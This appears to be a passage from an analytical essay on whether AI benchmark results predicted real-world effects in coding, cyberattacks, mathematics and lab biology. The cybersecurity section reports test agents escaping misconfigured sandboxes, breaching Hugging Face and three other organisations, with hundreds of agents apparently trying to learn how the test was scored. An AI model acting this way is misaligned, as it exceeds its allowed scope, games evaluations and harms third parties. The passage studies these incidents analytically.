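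The table gives their estimates for autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, and for interactive agents, which edit files while the programmer supervises. The last column also includes background agents, which work alone and submit pull requests. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three kinds of tool |
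|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 in the last column is the paper's headline increase of 180% in coding activity. It combines separate estimates from partly different groups of developers. It also averages each person's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a month to three counts as much as a full-time programmer. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised commits by 62% rather than 109%.

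Some of the shrinkage down the table may come from the units. Agents tend to write wordy code, so counting lines exaggerates their contribution. Counting releases could understate it, because a team that releases monthly will still make 12 releases a year even if each contains twice as many features.

Data on use avoid that problem. Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had risen moderately overall since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of the apps had almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people are slow to discover good ones. Their data also leave out software that firms write for their own staff, who may be waiting to use it.

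### A lasting bottleneck or a delay?

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with more human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is how heavily the stage depends on what comes before it, and *σ* is how easily more input from the previous stage can replace human effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3 and extra input is a very poor substitute for human effort. With an illustrative *θ* of 0.4, tripling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 18%, and unlimited code raises it by 19%. A model that writes even more code is then almost useless at this stage, but one that does the reviewing could be very valuable.

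The result depends heavily on *σ*. METR (2026) considers a similar case, in which a researcher produces eight times as much code. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *A*^*θ*, and with the same *θ* her output would be 2.3 times as high, compared with about 1.2 times at *σ* = 0.25.

On the normal-technology view, we should expect shrinking gains. He and colleagues compare their company to the firms that bought computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which became more productive only later, once they had also reorganised work and taught people new skills. When coding gets faster, the bottleneck moves to review, then to release decisions, and eventually to customers' limited time for new software.

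Someone who holds the capability-trend view can read the same numbers as a snapshot of tools that did only the early steps. Interactive agents raised releases by about twice as much as autocomplete had, and background agents now submit pull requests themselves. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to AI within months. In Merali's second experiment, the work would often have been better without the person.

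In the table, the effect on commits tripled from autocomplete to interactive agents, while the effect on releases doubled. Users therefore received a larger gain, but it was a smaller share of the gain in commits. The rapid switch to AI review is good evidence that a willing firm can reorganise quickly, but weaker evidence that the bottleneck has gone, because nobody has shown that the AI reviewers catch what people used to catch.

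Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that better models increase uplift. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, the effect on commits fell and then steadied under two versions of Claude Opus, and rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, had no such rise. But a test by He and colleagues gives reason for caution. At their company, output seemed to jump after new models came out, but it seemed to jump just as much after a release date the researchers had made up, because developers were using AI more every month.

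An experiment could separate the effect of better models from that of reorganisation. A large firm would give some teams each new model and keep others on an old one. Within each group, half of the teams would also redesign how they review and release code. For a year or more, the firm would record how many features customers used, how many serious faults customers met and how many hours of human work each feature took. If new models increased the number of features customers used even in teams that kept their old process, that would support the idea that productivity gains are only delayed and that more autonomous systems will remove the delay. If only the redesigned teams improved, and improved about as much with the old model, the organisation would be the main limit.

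Teams might resent having to use an old model, as METR's developers resented working without AI. A less demanding test would be to repeat Demirer and colleagues' estimates for each new generation of tools. The percentage gain in releases was 28% of the percentage gain in commits for autocomplete and 19% for interactive agents. If that ratio rose well above 28% without an increase in faults or unused apps, AI would be helping with the later stages of software development too.

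## Where did test results foretell real-world effects, and where did they not?

Coding tools have multiplied the code programmers write but added only modestly to the software they release, because people still have to review, approve and launch it. Someone breaking into a computer network doesn't have to wait for others to do this, and a mathematical proof can be correct without anyone's approval, but a person still has to carry out a laboratory experiment by hand. Models have had striking test results in cybersecurity, mathematics and biology, but the real-world effects so far have differed greatly across the three fields.

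### A hacking test that was meant to last

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculates 80% time horizons for self-contained hacking exercises, much as METR does for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a February 2026 estimate that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

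Nobody can say how far above, because only six of the exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI also builds simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. A later version finished it in six of ten. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given initial access.

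AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). In December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

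The jump from never to always exaggerates the difference between the models, because a single obstacle Sol couldn't get past gave it a score of zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a less abrupt gain on separate tasks that use real, current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15% for Sol.

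Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off some standard Windows defences for technical reasons. A set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The models also ran without the safeguards that public versions have. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

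But Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. An attacker can choose among thousands of companies and target those with weaker defenses.

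### Tests that reached real networks

By then, models had entered real networks without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

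These incidents happened in misconfigured tests rather than in deployment, so they don't show how often models would cause such breaches in ordinary use. The laboratories had asked the models to hack something, which few customers do, and the models hacked the wrong target. Laboratories also run many tests, and nobody has published how many had similar faults but ended harmlessly.

People usually reply, correctly, that Hugging Face didn't have to adopt anything for an agent to break in. Kapoor had already exempted cyberattacks from the argument about slow adoption for this reason. The incidents are a problem for that argument only if someone extends it from law firms to every use of AI.

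AISI had been unable to say whether skill on an undefended simulation would carry over to real organisations. By the end of July it had done so in four cases, although we don't know how well defended those organisations were. These cases are evidence about external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Deliberate attacks with AI agents became widespread a few months later, and they needed much less skill than AISI's tests demanded. In July an anonymous programmer published ARTEX, a free program that coordinates AI agents in an attack and works with models from many companies. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) relays an FBI warning that attackers had been using it since at least August, some with little technical expertise. South Korean police arrested seven people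 over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang used ARTEX in most of the attacks and stole about 8.2 million records in total. Intrusions surged in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

The American cybersecurity agency CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents of this kind, but that the tools change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques or the weaknesses targeted (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). The NCSC likewise found that attackers were mostly exploiting basic mistakes such as leaked passwords. Zero Energy tested whether a model could find an original route through a carefully built network, whereas the criminals of autumn 2026 mostly wanted a tool that would check many targets for an easy way in.

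A model first completed The Last Ones in April, six months before the surge in October. The timing of the surge may have depended more on ARTEX than on any model, so the test result may have been a less useful warning than the gap suggests. Agents probably didn't need Mythos Preview's skill to use a leaked password, and many attackers paired ARTEX with freely available open models. In terms of Narayanan's four stages, the capability seems to have existed before there was a product that used it, and early adoption took about three months once the product appeared.

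In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC correctly predicted that most attackers would repurpose commercial and open models. It also expected the most significant development to be the use of AI to discover and exploit new vulnerabilities. That may still happen, but it didn't drive the attacks that autumn. Tests and expert forecasts correctly indicated that AI would become useful to attackers, but were less accurate about how attackers would use it.

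It is also unclear whether the number of successful attacks has departed from its earlier trend. CISA didn't say how many incidents it had handled. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no figure to compare with earlier years. AI's role in a single attack can also be uncertain. Britain's prime minister said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November appeared to have involved AI tools, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding.

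### From exam questions to open problems

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems rather than the original 50. Errors in the original set can explain only part of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors, the rate for FrontierMath as a whole, and the early model had answered all of those correctly but been marked wrong, its true score would still have been below 50%.

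FrontierMath problems have known answers, unlike the open problems in research mathematics. Until late 2025 there was little evidence that models could do research mathematics alone. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported one of the first claims that a model had done so, made by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt. Less than a year later, companies were claiming solutions to Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions (one of them solved long before AI) for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Some of the claims have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

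| Claim | Date | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved an open problem | December 2025 | Schmitt presented it; peer review was pending |
| Claude improved an old result related to the Riemann Hypothesis | August 2026 | Anthropic's own account |
| An OpenAI model solved a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids | September 2026 | Mathematicians who think it appears correct but haven't fully vetted it |
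| Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis | November 2026 | The Lean and Mathlib communities, by computer |
| The same work proves a generalised version | November 2026 | Alpöge's own account; the communities certified only the classical version |
| Claude proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | November 2026 | Anthropic's own account |

The August and September entries are based on HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and the last entry comes from the newsletter thezvi. Accounts of the September result differ. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* describes it as a partial solution and reports that the effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems.

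The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and published the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The main risks with such a check are that the code proves a slightly different statement or that a fault in the checking program lets a bad step through.

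The communities around Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, checked both the theorem's statement and its proof within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers then ran the proof through several checkers, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the groups' "full confidence" in the result. The checkers don't rely on Anthropic's word, so it matters very little that the company had listed its shares on the stock market that same week, which would be a reason to distrust an ordinary company announcement.

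The rise in FrontierMath scores foretold that models would become useful for research mathematics, but gave hardly any warning of how far they would get. Models saturated Tier 4 in September, the month of OpenAI's claim and two months before the Riemann proof, which left little time to prepare. Even a near-perfect score wouldn't have justified predicting a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, since no benchmark problem is remotely as hard. The scale of the effort also mattered, since a model that fails a benchmark problem may solve a harder one when a company spends millions of dollars on the attempt, or when a mathematician steers the model towards a promising approach, as Alpöge did.

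The proof has a large effect within mathematics, because a great many published theorems assume the Riemann Hypothesis and no longer need to. Its effect elsewhere is small, and it has no immediate practical applications. The community established that the proof was correct in one day but may need years to absorb it. No human yet fully understands the argument, although thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. The Clay Institute is undecided about the prize, and its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

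### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025, some models had outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, according to AISI findings reported in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This raised the worry that a model could enable an untrained person to make a dangerous virus.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models of the day, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received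 goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1%, almost 40% higher than the rate without AI.

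Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 stages.

Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Both figures were far too high. But the forecasts implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial can't rule that out, because 2.25 lies inside both ranges. The trial is better evidence that the work is very hard for beginners than that AI doesn't help them.

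The models' high scores may not have translated into more help for participants partly because benchmark questions come from experts, who use the right terms and would notice a wrong answer, while a beginner may do neither. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The participants who used the models most were no more successful than the rest, and the AI group's trust in the models declined over the eight weeks.

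AISI's findings are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The two sets of results can both be right. A large gain at an early step, such as writing a plan, can shrink by the end of the work, as it does between writing code and releasing software. Novices who succeed with AI might also have managed without it, since 55% of the people without AI in Hong and colleagues' trial learned to grow cells.

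The participants in this trial mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks, so the results are weak evidence of what a beginner could do now. No randomised trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

### What makes the transfer quick?

One possible explanation for these differences is that test results carry over quickly when the work is digital, someone can check the result, and nobody has to give permission, but slowly when the work requires manual skill or depends on an institution. This seems to fit the three fields, but it is easy to find three conditions that fit three fields after the fact. Comparing separate activities within each field is a stricter test of the explanation.

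| Activity | Digital? | Quick to check? | Needs permission? | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking badly protected networks | Yes | Yes | No | Widespread within months |
| Defending them | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Slower; programmes still maturing |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes | Yes | No | Riemann Hypothesis proved |
| Winning acceptance and a prize for it | Yes | No | Yes | At least two years |
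| Growing cells | No | Within days | No | Probable modest gain |
| Choosing DNA fragments to assemble | Yes | No | No | No clear gain |

The last two activities don't fit. Growing cells was supposed to depend on tacit skill, which people usually learn by watching a mentor, yet AI seemed to help most with that task. Among all participants, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Choosing DNA fragments mostly involves comparing sequences on a screen, but the models often gave wrong answers, even though Hong and colleagues had picked them partly for their scores on a benchmark of such problems. People with AI ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

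The user's ability to catch mistakes therefore seems to matter more than whether the work is digital. A beginner who follows written steps for growing cells can see within days whether the cells are alive, but she can't tell a wrong DNA sequence from a right one until she has assembled it and sent it off for analysis. An attacker's agents get immediate feedback on whether a password works, and the attacker doesn't have to understand what they did. That may be why AI has helped novice hackers more than novice biologists.

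Attack and defence are a better test of the third condition, because both sides can use the same models on the same networks. An attacker can act on a weakness as soon as an agent finds it, while the defender has to test a repair, schedule an interruption and get approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC expects AI to be the best defence against these attacks in the long run, but says the programmes will take time to mature. For now, it recommends the same basic precautions as before.

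However, failure also hurts attackers less than defenders. A Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and is known to have got into nine, or roughly 4%. That is a good result for a spy, who can ignore the other 190, but a defender who stopped only 4% of intruders would be useless. A mathematician can likewise discard a thousand failed proofs if Lean accepts the next one. The gap between capability and reliability hardly slows these users, whereas a novice loses days of work to a failed experiment. The fact that failure does so little harm to these users may explain the quick effects at least as well as the absence of gatekeepers does. The two explanations are hard to separate, since institutions tend to require permission where mistakes do serious harm.

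Another weakness of the comparison between fields is that the models were of different ages. When the biology trial ended in August 2025, the best score on Tier 4 was still about 5%, no model had completed The Last Ones, and models had achieved little in mathematics or cybersecurity outside the tests. Biology stood out because its scores were already high. That is a good reason to doubt that those tests measured what a beginner needs, but it isn't evidence that biology would still lag if novices repeated the trial with the models that proved the Riemann Hypothesis and broke into Zero Energy.
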